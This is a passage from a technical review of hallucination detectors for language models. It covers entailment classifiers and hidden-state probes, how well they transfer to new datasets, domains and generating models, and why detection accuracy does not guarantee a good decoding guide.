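| Verifier | 33.34 | 57.31 | 13.44 | 21.51 | 17.54 | 30.62 |

On WebNLG, the verifier beats every version of the general classifier on both measures. On GenWiki, the general classifier with both hypotheses doubles the FactKB score of beam search, while the verifier adds less than 3 points. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the general classifier generalizes better because it was trained on other datasets. But the general classifier also reduces the BLEU score by more than two-thirds, while the verifier reduces it by less than a fifth.

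### More faithful text or damaged text?

BLEU fell from 37 to 12. An accurate description can score low on BLEU because it uses different words from the reference, but rewording is unlikely to explain a drop this large. METEOR, which is more tolerant of rewording, also fell, from 61.4 to 49.6.

The FactKB gain is also hard to interpret. With BART-large and the verifier on WebNLG, the average FactKB score was 18 for inputs with one triple, 33 for two to four, and 43 for five to seven. Inputs with one triple should be the easiest to describe faithfully, so the score must depend on something besides faithfulness, perhaps length or the number of names. A guide that changed the form of the output could raise the score without removing any errors.

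Human graders could settle the question, but they judged only WebNLG outputs. They compared guided descriptions from T5-large with beam search descriptions of the same 127 inputs. The table shows the share of comparisons in which they preferred the guided description, excluding ties.

| Guide | Faithfulness | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General classifier | 56.1% | 56.7% | 36.1% |
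| Verifier | 59.1% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

If each pair of descriptions got one verdict, the general classifier must have won 37 of 66 comparisons on faithfulness, which could easily be chance. It would have won 22 of 61 on readability, and a result that lopsided would arise by chance only about one time in 25. Even on WebNLG, then, the evidence that the general classifier made the prose worse is stronger than the evidence that it made the prose more faithful. BLEU fell by 5 to 14 points on WebNLG, depending on the version, and by 19 to 26 points on GenWiki, so the GenWiki text probably suffered more, and nobody has shown that it contained fewer errors.

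The damage most likely comes from scoring unfinished sentences, to which Qiu and colleagues found the general classifier tends to give low scores. When they removed the changing weight w for T5-large on WebNLG, BLEU fell by a further 12 points and FactKB by only 0.8.

The BART-large results on GenWiki are better evidence for the general classifier. Its backward-only version beat the verifier on FactKB (16.5 against 15.7) as well as on all three quality measures, including BLEU (31.1 against 29.5). However, its lead was small, and beam search still had the best quality scores.

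TWEAK also used the same weight α for both classifiers, although the verifier's score is an average log-probability and the general classifier's is an entailment score, so the same α can influence decoding more with one classifier than with the other. With BART-large, Qiu and colleagues tried a range of weights and found the same trade-off on both new datasets, but they did not compare the classifiers' faithfulness at equal BLEU, which would be fairer. TWEAK therefore shows that a specialized classifier can lose its advantage outside its own dataset, but not that the general classifier works well there.

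A classifier can also have both kinds of training. Harary and colleagues took a general entailment model and trained it further on fragments, labelled much as in FATE. They tested it on fragments of summaries from RAGTruth, which was not among its training datasets. The extra training raised its F1 for spotting unsupported text from 27.5 to 47.6, and from 4.9 to 27.0 on fragments from the first third of a sentence. This directly tests the change from full sentences to fragments. The model also improved on full sentences.

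### What broader training data added

TWEAK's general classifier came from the project that created Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset with about 163,000 training examples. People wrote the examples over three rounds to fool the then-current models, so shortcuts such as word overlap should be less useful.

*Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models* (Barrantes and Herudek, 2020) tested whether adding ANLI to MultiNLI training improved results on the 373 pairs of news sentences that Falke and colleagues had used. These pairs differ from ANLI in both task and domain, since ANLI comes mostly from Wikipedia and is unrelated to summarisation. Adding ANLI raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 71.3% to 75.3% for BERT, from 78.6% to 82.6% for RoBERTa and from 79.4% to 81.0% for XLNet.

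A gain of 4 points is only 15 pairs. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa without ANLI added 7 points, and the researchers' BERT also scored 7 points higher than the one in Falke and colleagues' study, for reasons they could not identify. The choice of model and details of the set-up therefore mattered at least as much as the adversarial examples. The best model still sometimes made the old mistake. For example, a man named Saleh had said that a masked militant appeared in several beheading videos, but the model strongly preferred a summary in which Saleh himself appeared in them.

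Developers later trained checkers specifically to judge whether a source supports a claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these checkers on 12 datasets, which include summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, dialogue and claims that require several steps of reasoning. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

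| Checker | Parameters | Training examples | Average | Lowest dataset | Highest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 | 45.7 | 92.2 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 | 68.1 | 90.0 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 | 70.0 | 91.0 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 92.4 |

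These results mostly test changes of task and domain together. AlignScore has by far the largest training set, which covers seven tasks, yet its scores vary the most. Its average is also lower than that of FactCG, which is only a slightly larger model and was trained on about a ninetieth as many examples, so the quantity of training data alone was not enough. The other three checkers are much larger models, which may explain part of their lead.

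Comparing FaithLens with FactCG, which draws on the same data, partly separates these factors. When Si and colleagues simply fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on those data, it averaged 79.1, only a point above FactCG, which is about a twentieth of the size. Their full method adds written explanations, discards examples with doubtful labels or little variety, and finishes with reinforcement learning. It reached 86.4, about the same as GPT-5.2 at 86.1. How developers used the data therefore mattered more than the size of the checker.

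Benchmark scores also depend on the set-up. Si and colleagues report 89.0 for MiniCheck on LFQA, a question-answering dataset, while Eliav and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55.6% on a subset of LFQA. The two scores use different measures, and Si and colleagues used a version of the benchmark that others had cleaned of ambiguous and mislabelled examples. Those made up about 16% of the original, probably too few to explain a 33-point gap. A single published score is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform elsewhere.

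### New tasks and subject domains

MiniCheck, the most widely tested of these checkers, transfers unevenly to new data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested it on about 3,000 short, human-labelled claims from biographies and reported a macro-F1 of 0.827, close to GPT-4o's 0.840. Each claim contained a single fact, which suits such a checker well.

*MuninAI* (2026) tested a smaller version of MiniCheck on RAGTruth's three tasks and reports an AUROC of 95% for question answering, but only 71% for summaries and 72% for text written from data tables. The whole test used 120 responses, so each figure is rough, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points. The developers needed the checker only for question answering and treated it as validated only for that task.

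*FISCAL* (2025) tested the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on two datasets from finance, a new domain for the classifier. MiniCheck classified 69.2% of claims correctly on FinDVer and 58.6% on Fin-Fact. Further training on synthetic financial claims raised these figures to 75.6% and 62.6%, which suggests that some of the errors came from unfamiliar financial text. Accuracy on Fin-Fact was still low, so many of the errors there probably have another cause, or the synthetic claims were not similar enough to the real ones.

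### Text from newer models

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested the same checkers on summaries from several generations of models. The first column covers fine-tuned models such as BART, and the next two cover large language models such as GPT-3.5. The last column is *FaithBench* (2024), which has human-labelled summaries by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on faithful summaries and its accuracy on hallucinated ones, so random guessing gives 50%.

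| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 81.6% | 82.6% | 76.3% | 65.9% |

HHEM-1.0, a 2023 Vectara model, appears to be the large entailment model in the 2024 comparison. HHEM-1.0 and AlignScore did little better than guessing on summaries by large language models. MiniCheck did about as well on these as on the older summaries, so a change of generating model doesn't always make an entailment classifier perform worse.

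The low scores on RAGTruth also reflect the length of the text. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into separate claims, HHEM-1.0 rose from 53.4% to 66.2% and AlignScore from 52.8% to 67.9%, but MiniCheck fell from 79.4% to 73.3%.

MiniCheck's drop on FaithBench is harder to interpret because FaithBench uses 75 articles whose summaries had divided other detectors. The drop therefore reflects both newer models and deliberately difficult cases. On the same benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% when its prompt included nine other labelled summaries of the same article, compared with 68.8% for the best prompt without them.

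Checkers often learn from errors that a language model has inserted on purpose, which may differ from those a model makes by accident. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) trained a checker this way to identify types of error. On the paper's own benchmark, built by the same process, the checker scored 92.3% and GPT-5 scored 49.1%. On FRANK, an outside benchmark, the checker scored 77.2% and GPT-5 scored 76.5%, although there they only had to separate correct text from incorrect text. Most of the checker's lead on the first benchmark must have come from familiarity with that benchmark's error types and construction.

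*HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on scientific peer reviews into which language models had inserted errors. The detectors were trained on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B. When Mistral or Llama models inserted the errors instead, F1 on the simplest task rose or fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The instructions and error types stayed the same, so this was a mild test. On 1,161 real reviews, the best detector found all 20 genuine hallucinations but also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews. With about 250 false alarms, only about 7% of its flags were correct.

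Harary and colleagues built their decoding guide on a LLaMA model, but it also improved XSum summaries by models from a different family, OLMo. The share of sentences that MiniCheck classified as supported rose from 68.3% to 76.1% for the one-billion-parameter OLMo and from 85.2% to 87.5% for the seven-billion-parameter one. Although the two families divide text into tokens differently, the delay was moderate. With the guide, the smaller OLMo took about 2.6 times as long to write a summary and the larger one about 1.4 times as long.

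### Long documents

Many checkers cannot take a long document at once, so they have to use parts of it as the premise. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes the usual way of doing this. In that study, AlignScore splits the source into overlapping chunks of about 350 tokens and combines their scores as Falke and colleagues did with single source sentences. Evidence spread over distant chunks therefore remains a problem. MiniCheck's training examples require evidence from several sentences, and its seven-billion-parameter version can take up to 32,000 tokens.

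Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six automatic measures on science fiction stories, European court judgments and computer science papers, which changed the domain as well as the length. GPT-4o rewrote the summaries in seven ways that should not affect their faithfulness, such as paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negation. AlignScore and one version of SummaC were especially unreliable, and AlignScore's scores fell sharply for paraphrased legal summaries. MiniCheck's scores changed little, except for the negations.

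The study had no human labels, so it measured how stable the scores were, not how accurate. A checker that gave every summary the same score would appear perfectly stable. Scores also depended on how much of the source the checker received. For the same legal summaries, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with single source sentences to 0.64 when each came with two more sentences on either side.

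A checker can still guide generation if a change raises every candidate's score equally. Sensitivity to paraphrase is more harmful because competing candidates often express the same content in different words, and the checker would then choose between them by their wording.

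## Hidden-state probes on data unlike their training data

An entailment classifier always takes a premise and a hypothesis as input, whereas a hidden-state probe takes thousands of numbers that encode, among other things, the text's topic, format and style, because the language model uses these to predict the next token. The probe learns whatever combination of numbers separates the hallucinated training examples from the faithful ones. That combination usually keeps working on similar data, even if it has little to do with hallucination. On other data, the probe may fail to separate the two or may score faithful text as more hallucinated.

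### Why a near-perfect fit can mislead

A logistic regression with 4,096 weights and a constant can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 examples, even if the labels are random. A high score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the probe detects a real pattern. In *Grounding Probes*, a probe with 5,120 weights had an AUROC of 99.95% on the 15,090 RAGTruth responses used to train it, but only 80.1% on test responses from the same dataset. Compressing the hidden states to their 512 main directions of variation raised the test score to 89.4%. A well-chosen penalty on large weights worked slightly better.

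These measures stop a probe from fitting chance patterns in a small sample, but they don't help when a misleading pattern runs through the whole dataset.

Suppose a probe uses only two features. Feature u responds to unsupported content and averages +1 in hallucinated answers and −1 in faithful ones. Feature s responds to a chatty style. In the training data, a chatbot wrote the hallucinated answers and people wrote the faithful ones, so s averages +2 in hallucinated answers and −2 in faithful ones. Both features vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear probe then computes

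total = 2u + 4s

and σ turns the total into a probability of hallucination. Style gets twice the weight because it separates the two groups twice as well.

| Data | Average s, hallucinated and faithful | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of u alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | +2 and −2 | 99.9% | 92% |
| Style unrelated to truth | 0 and 0 | 74% | 92% |
| Style reversed | −2 and +2 | 3% | 92% |

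In the last row, a typical hallucinated answer has u = 1 and s = −2. Its total is −6, so the probe assigns it a 0.2% probability of hallucination. A test set from the same source as the training data would not reveal this error, since the probe would score 99.9% there too.

### New tasks and artificial errors

CH-Wang and colleagues trained separate probes for news summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions, then tested each probe on the other tasks. LLaMA-2-13B generated all the text, all the hallucinations were contextual, and every probe had the same amount of training data. The table gives F1 for detecting responses that contain a hallucination.

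| Tested on | Random flags | Trained on the same task | Trained on news | Trained on dialogue | Trained on restaurants | Trained on both other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.43 | 0.70 | – | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Dialogue | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 | – | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.71 | – | 0.71 |

CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes don't generalize across tasks. This fits the restaurant results, where a detector that flagged everything would have scored about 0.70 because 54% of the descriptions contained a hallucination. On dialogue, the transferred probes beat random flags by only 2 to 5 points. But on news, they scored only 2 to 5 points lower than a probe trained on news and roughly matched SummaC.

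The score of 0.06 also doesn't rule out using the probe to guide generation. The probe trained on news must have missed nearly all the hallucinated restaurant descriptions, which can happen if its probabilities are all too low for the new task. It might still have ranked the descriptions sensibly, and guiding generation requires only a ranking. CH-Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC, which measures ranking, so their results don't show whether it did.

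They also tested whether artificial errors can replace natural ones in training. For news, they used an existing set of human-written summaries into which people had inserted errors. For the other tasks, they mostly changed the source and left the human-written response alone, so the wording of those responses can't reveal their labels. For example, one response called Elvis one of the most famous musicians of the 20th century, and the altered source called him one of the least well-known.

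| Task | Natural errors in training | Artificial errors in training |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 |

These F1 scores are for natural errors in LLaMA's own text. The artificial news set was smaller than the natural one, which may explain part of the first gap, but the other two artificial sets matched their natural counterparts in size. On restaurants, the probe trained on artificial errors scored 0.99 on similar artificial errors but was no use on natural ones by this measure. Because the labels didn't depend on how the replies were worded, the likely causes are the change from human-written to model-written text and a different mix of errors.

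### Scores that come from the benchmark

A probe can also score well on a benchmark without detecting hallucination. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. It reports that four of the datasets supply both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, so differences in wording can reveal the label. Comparing the words of the hallucinated and reference answers, without using a language model, gave an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval, 89% on a legal dataset, 71% on a medical one and 69% on TruthfulQA.

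That comparison needs the reference answer, so it can't be deployed as a detector, and its success doesn't prove that probes use the same cue. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored only 54% on HaluEval. Their own probe, DRIFT, provides better evidence. It uses the differences between hidden states at four upper layers of Llama-3.3-70B, and it scored 96% on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 62% when the model wrote its own answers. Subtler errors in the new answers could explain some of that 34-point drop, but the original score is still a poor estimate of performance in use.

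Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each of the six datasets and tested it on the other five. The average AUROC across these 30 transfers was 50%, the same as guessing. The worst transfer, from RAGTruth to HaluBench (a set of questions from several subjects), scored 31%, which suggests that the pattern reversed, as in the two-feature example.

This is weaker evidence of fragility than it looks, because three of the six probes scored below 50% even on their own dataset and so had learned nothing that could transfer. The six transfers among the other three probes' datasets averaged 60%. The best, from HaluEval to HaluBench, reached 73%. That contradicts the paper's claim that transfer works only between datasets built in the same way, since the paper classes HaluEval as ready-made and HaluBench as freely generated.

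The small training sets are a more likely cause of many of these failures. Most of the datasets had 500 examples, 400 of them for training, while DRIFT has 49,164 features. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark, saying that all their methods scored between 43% and 57% on it, but their results table includes one method at 78%. The probes in *Grounding Probes* had about 38 times as many training examples and reached 88% to 89% on RAGTruth, so the signal is present, but 400 examples were not enough to find it.

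### Single neurons across subjects

Some detectors use a small set of individual neurons instead of whole hidden states. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained such detectors for five models on 1,000 questions from each of six domains. The average AUROC was 78.3% when a detector was tested on its training domain and 56.3% when it was tested on a different one.

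Vaddi and Vaddi used very different domains, with tasks such as labelling the sentiment of financial phrases and spotting vulnerable code, and they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Few people would call misjudging the tone of a sentence a hallucination, so poor transfer between these tasks is weak evidence about how well detectors of invented facts transfer. The choice of neurons was also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector on the same data with a different random seed, on average only 47% of the neurons used by either version were used by both.

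Transfer is better when the task stays the same. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested similar detectors on three question-answering datasets, one of them biomedical, using the model Gemma 3 4B. Detectors trained on one dataset beat chance on each of the others, in all six pairings. This included the detectors for the biomedical dataset and one of the general datasets, which had no neurons in common, so finding different neurons doesn't necessarily mean that the signal is different.

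### Training on many datasets

If a probe learns the quirks of its dataset, training it on many datasets with different quirks should help. In the two-feature example, the probe would then give little weight to a style that accompanies hallucination in one dataset and truth in another. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea. It examines whether a single hyperplane, the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between two classes, can separate true from false statements of every kind.

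They collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and held out all eight datasets from three of the tasks (closed-book questions, news summaries and sentence completion), so the test included both closed-book and contextual errors. Their probes used the outputs of selected attention heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at the last token. The table gives average accuracy on the eight datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The "difference of averages" probe works like Lee and colleagues' mean-shift classifier.

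| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All of these, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% | 71.6% |

The TruthfulQA probe had scored 82.3% on TruthfulQA, so it lost nearly all its ability on new data. Training probes on 41 datasets recovered much of that ability. These probes also did better than asking the model whether an answer was correct, which scored 64.8%. The difference-of-averages probe reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B.

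The variety of the data mattered more than the amount. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding tasks generally raised accuracy. A developer who can label only a fixed number of examples would therefore do better to draw them from many sources.

These results are still weaker evidence about hallucination than they seem, because most of the wrong answers were artificial. For many datasets with only one correct answer, GPT-4-turbo wrote a convincing false one. If the probe learned to recognize GPT-4's style in the training tasks, it would also do better on held-out tasks where GPT-4 wrote the false answers. This is a real concern given the results on XSum, a news dataset whose reference summaries served as the correct examples even though most of them contain unsupported details. A logistic regression trained partly on XSum reached 90.2% there, compared with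 64.0% when XSum and all other summaries were left out of training. Much of that 26-point gain probably came from distinguishing GPT-4's summaries from human ones.

GPT-4's style can't explain all of the transfer, because the difference-of-averages probe scored 73.1% on Story Cloze, a sentence-completion dataset that comes with its own wrong endings. But choosing a sensible story ending is a different task from detecting an invented fact. The study provides good evidence for training on varied data and only moderate evidence for a universal direction of truth.

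### Long answers and mathematics

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on text that models had generated. They prompted models for long, detailed answers about many subjects, including biographies, court cases and scientific citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to check each name, date, citation or similar item and labelled it as supported or not. The unsupported items are closed-book hallucinations, since the models had no source text.

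The probe scores every token, and an item gets the highest score of any of its tokens, so a single fabricated name isn't averaged away. The training set had about 25,000 answers, including short answers to trivia questions. The table gives AUROC for linear probes and for the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty. One of these measures, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

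| Test data | Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | Best uncertainty measure, 8B | Probe, Llama-3.3-70B | Best uncertainty measure, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 85.4% | 76.0% | 86.7% | 71.4% |
| Short trivia answers | 91.8% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 84.2% |
| Medical answers (held out) | 85.6% | 66.5% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics (held out) | 84.5% | 85.2% | 86.4% | 79.3% |

The probes' performance did not drop on the medical dataset, HealthBench. This dataset differs only modestly from the training data, because its answers are also long and factual and the training prompts already included biological topics. The mathematics dataset, MATH, differs much more. It has no names or dates to check, and the probe had to predict whether the final answer was wrong.

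Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to a broader signal of correctness. They may be right, but a solution's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions are more likely to score high. If harder problems lead to longer solutions and more errors, length alone would raise the AUROC. For the smaller model, semantic entropy did slightly better than the probe on mathematics, so the probe's only advantage there was speed.

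Probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Probes trained only on long answers came within 5 points of specialized probes on short trivia answers. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 10 points behind specialized probes on long answers, however many short examples they had. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but closing this gap when guiding long texts would require training on more than short answers.

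Labelling errors limit all these scores. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues did not train their probes to detect contradictions of a supplied source, and they note that a false claim about a relationship between two real people may contain no fabricated item.

A probe may also have little to detect when the model is confidently wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes controlled experiments on hallucinations caused by spurious correlations in a model's training data. These errors often came with high confidence, and probes of the model's internal states had trouble detecting them. More varied training data for the probe may not help, because the language model itself has learned the spurious correlations.

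### A new generating model

When a new model writes the text, a developer might apply the probe's weights to the new model's hidden states, or keep applying them to the old model's hidden states as it processes the new model's text.

A probe's weights fail on a new model's hidden states even if the vectors have the same length, because each model encodes information in its own coordinates. Two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so the old model's direction captures almost nothing of the new model's. A pilot study in *CHORD* (2026) moved three kinds of probe between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-8B. The probes worked well on the model they were trained on, but their AUROC fell to nearly random on the others.

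A detector works far better when it keeps the model it was trained on, even if another model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector on each of five models, making small adjustments to the model's weights, and had it judge text by the other four. The AUROC was typically within 2 to 4 points of the AUROC on text by the detector's own model. Detectors based on larger models did better. Text from larger models was harder to judge, perhaps because it contained correct facts that the smaller models did not know.

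*Grounding Probes* applies the same idea to contextual hallucination. A language model, called the observer, processes the source, the question and the finished response without generating any text, and a logistic regression detects hallucination from its hidden states. The method can therefore check text from closed models such as GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders can't access. With four observers, the probes' AUROC on RAGTruth was 87.9% to 89.4%. Asking the same observers directly whether anything in the response was unsupported gave 41.8% to 72.8%. However, the probes were trained on thousands of labels, while the direct question used a single untuned prompt.

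RAGTruth contains text from six generators, and the main probes had seen all of them in training. To test the probes on an unseen generator, the researchers retrained them with one generator's text left out at a time. Because all six generators had answered the same prompts, the researchers also ran a version in which no test prompt appeared in the training data. On average the AUROC fell by 0.3 points, and the results are consistent with a loss of up to about 2 points. All six generators date from 2023, so a much newer model could be a harder test.

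Changing the dataset hurt the probes' performance more than changing the generator. On HaluEval, the probes trained on RAGTruth scored 83.7% to 94.3% on question answering, 68.2% to 80.4% on dialogue and 64.3% to 70.4% on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the dialogue scores, but it contains summaries, and the probes still lost at least 10 points on them. The high question-answering scores may overstate the probes' performance, because wording reveals so much about HaluEval's labels.

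### Attention patterns that carry over

*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a detector work on the internals of a model it was not trained on. It uses attention instead of hidden states because attention weights mean the same thing in every transformer, but the heads have no standard order. For one hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had a correlation of 0.04.

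The order of the attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, and making the matching swap in the weights that combine their outputs, doesn't change what the layer computes. LEMON is a neural network whose output can't change when the heads within a layer are reordered. It treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as links between them, and also uses the probability that the language model gave each token. Since the order of layers does matter, LEMON handles differences in depth only approximately, by treating a shift of all the layers as unimportant.

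Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained each detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, using RAGTruth's three contextual tasks. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six held-out models.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| LEMON, better version | 69.4% |
| Token probabilities | 59.8% |
| Lookback ratios, after matching the heads | 57.1% |
| Lookback ratios | 51.5% |
| Hidden-state probe | 51.4% |

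The experiment put the hidden-state probe at a severe disadvantage by using layer 24 of every model and padding the shorter vectors. The comparison with token probabilities is more informative, and LEMON outperforms them by almost 10 points. Replacing the part of LEMON that ignores head order with an ordinary network lowered the AUROC to 58.7%, so the design seems to be responsible for the transfer.

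The same detectors then judged closed-book answers by ten other models and averaged an AUROC of 67.7%, compared with 53.8% for token probabilities. Performance barely fell even though the model, the dataset and the kind of hallucination had all changed. Each of the ten tests had at most 100 answers, but the detectors beat token probabilities for nine of the ten models. Their average is still far below the 85% or more that a probe can reach on a model it was trained for, so LEMON is useful mainly when a new model has no labelled outputs yet.

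### What the successful transfers have in common

At a minimum, the same model must compute the hidden states in training and in use. Even the model's numerical precision matters. An accidental mismatch in precision during the development of *Grounding Probes* lowered the AUROC by 2 to 16 points. Who or what wrote the text matters much less, as long as the probed model processes it.

The training examples also need to resemble the intended use in form and in the kind of error, and having more of them doesn't make up for a mismatch. *Grounding Probes* tested probes trained on whether models had answered closed-book questions correctly. They reached only 64% to 72% on RAGTruth, despite having 6.6 to 28 times as many training examples as the probes trained on RAGTruth itself. They also used a different layer and numerical precision and had no compression, but they still scored 8 to 21 points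 below uncompressed probes trained on RAGTruth. This is the most direct evidence that probes trained to detect recall errors are poor at detecting contextual hallucination.

When the kind of hallucination stayed the same, the probes that generalized best were trained on thousands of natural errors on varied subjects. The test data usually differed from the training data in its subject or in the model that generated it. Probes trained on one narrow dataset, on artificial errors or on a few hundred examples generalized worst. The probes that guided decoding in the 2024 comparison were trained on a single news dataset, so their poor results are weak evidence against a probe with broader training. Nobody has yet tried such a probe in the same decoder.

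## Why an accurate detector can be a weak guide

If a classifier can tell hallucinated text from faithful text, using it to choose what a model writes should reduce hallucination. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on four premises:

1. The classifier ranks faithful candidates above hallucinated ones written for the same prompt.
2. At least one candidate is faithful.
3. The scores are still reliable for the highest-scoring candidates, which are the ones a guide keeps.
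4. Well-chosen chunks add up to a good text.

A high AUROC on a detection benchmark establishes none of these.

### Ranking answers to the same prompt

Benchmarks usually pool examples from many prompts, so AUROC mostly compares a faithful answer to one question with a hallucinated answer to another. A classifier can rank many of these pairs correctly just by recognizing which questions are hard.

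Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 90% of candidates faithful, and half are hard, with 10% faithful. A classifier that recognizes only difficulty gives the same high score to every candidate for an easy prompt and the same low score to every candidate for a hard one. Easy prompts produce 90% of the faithful candidates, and hard prompts produce 90% of the hallucinated ones. If we pair a random faithful candidate with a random hallucinated one, the classifier therefore orders 81% of pairs correctly. Another 18% are ties, which count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 90%. The classifier is still useless as a guide, because it gives all the candidates for any one prompt the same score.

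Real detectors may get much of their accuracy from the question alone. In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks on hidden states to predict whether a model would answer a question wrongly. For LLaMA-2-7B on Natural Questions, the prediction was 71.8% accurate with only the question's hidden states and 72.8% with the answer's as well. Across 15 models, adding the answer raised accuracy by 1 to 9 percentage points. Because the question is the same for every candidate answer, a guide choosing among them can use only the information the answers add.

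In *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) built a probe, CLAP, to separate good from bad answers to the same question. CLAP takes the hidden states of an answer's last token at every layer, and a small transformer learns how much weight to give each layer. They trained it on each question's greedy answer plus eight or ten sampled ones, with no source text supplied.

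Training on sampled answers mattered more than the design of the probe. For Llama-7B, it raised AUROC on sampled test answers from 74.3% to 89.9% for CLAP and from 75.8% to 88.8% for an ordinary linear probe on the last layer. For the newer Llama-3.1-8B, CLAP's gain was smaller, from 69.6% to 74.9%. A probe trained only on greedy answers gets one answer per question, so it has no examples from which to learn what distinguishes two answers to the same question.

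However, the paper does not describe calculating AUROC separately for each question, so these figures appear to pool all the questions and may overstate how well CLAP would choose among candidate answers to the same question. The workshop version by Suresh and colleagues adds a comparison with SelfCheck, which uses either an entailment model or a prompt to test whether an answer is consistent with other samples. On greedy answers, SelfCheck scored 54% to 60% and CLAP scored 68% to 89%, but SelfCheck was not trained on labelled answers from these models.

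*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) directly tests whether a hidden-state probe can pick a correct answer from four that the model wrote to the same question. For the 39 test questions with both correct and incorrect answers, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, did so 35 times. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one answer had no readable result, and avoiding such answers was often enough to pick a correct one. When the researchers resampled until all four answers were readable, the probe picked correctly for 27 of 32 questions, compared with 20.7 expected by chance. The probe therefore still ranked answers better than chance, but surface features again did about as well.

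*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measure of ranking. For each question, it pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculates the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about facts such as a book's author or a person's spouse. A linear probe ranked answers better than any measure based on the model's output probabilities, by a relative 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. Hidden states can therefore help rank answers to the same question, at least when the probe has trained on the same kinds of fact, but the benefit depends heavily on the model.

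### What eight candidates can achieve

An idealized example shows how better ranking leads to better choices. Suppose a guide picks from eight independent candidates, each faithful with probability 0.5. A random pick is faithful 50% of the time. A perfect guide fails only when all eight are hallucinated, which has a probability of 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256, so it succeeds 99.6% of the time.

For an imperfect guide, suppose that the scores of hallucinated candidates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of faithful candidates follow one with mean d and the same standard deviation. The difference between a random faithful score and a random hallucinated score then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

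within-prompt AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An AUROC of 58% corresponds to d = 0.29, and one of 66% to d = 0.58.

The guide succeeds when the highest score belongs to a faithful candidate. With φ for the standard normal density, the probability of this is

P = 8 × ∫ ½ φ(x − d) × [½ Φ(x − d) + ½ Φ(x)]⁷ dx

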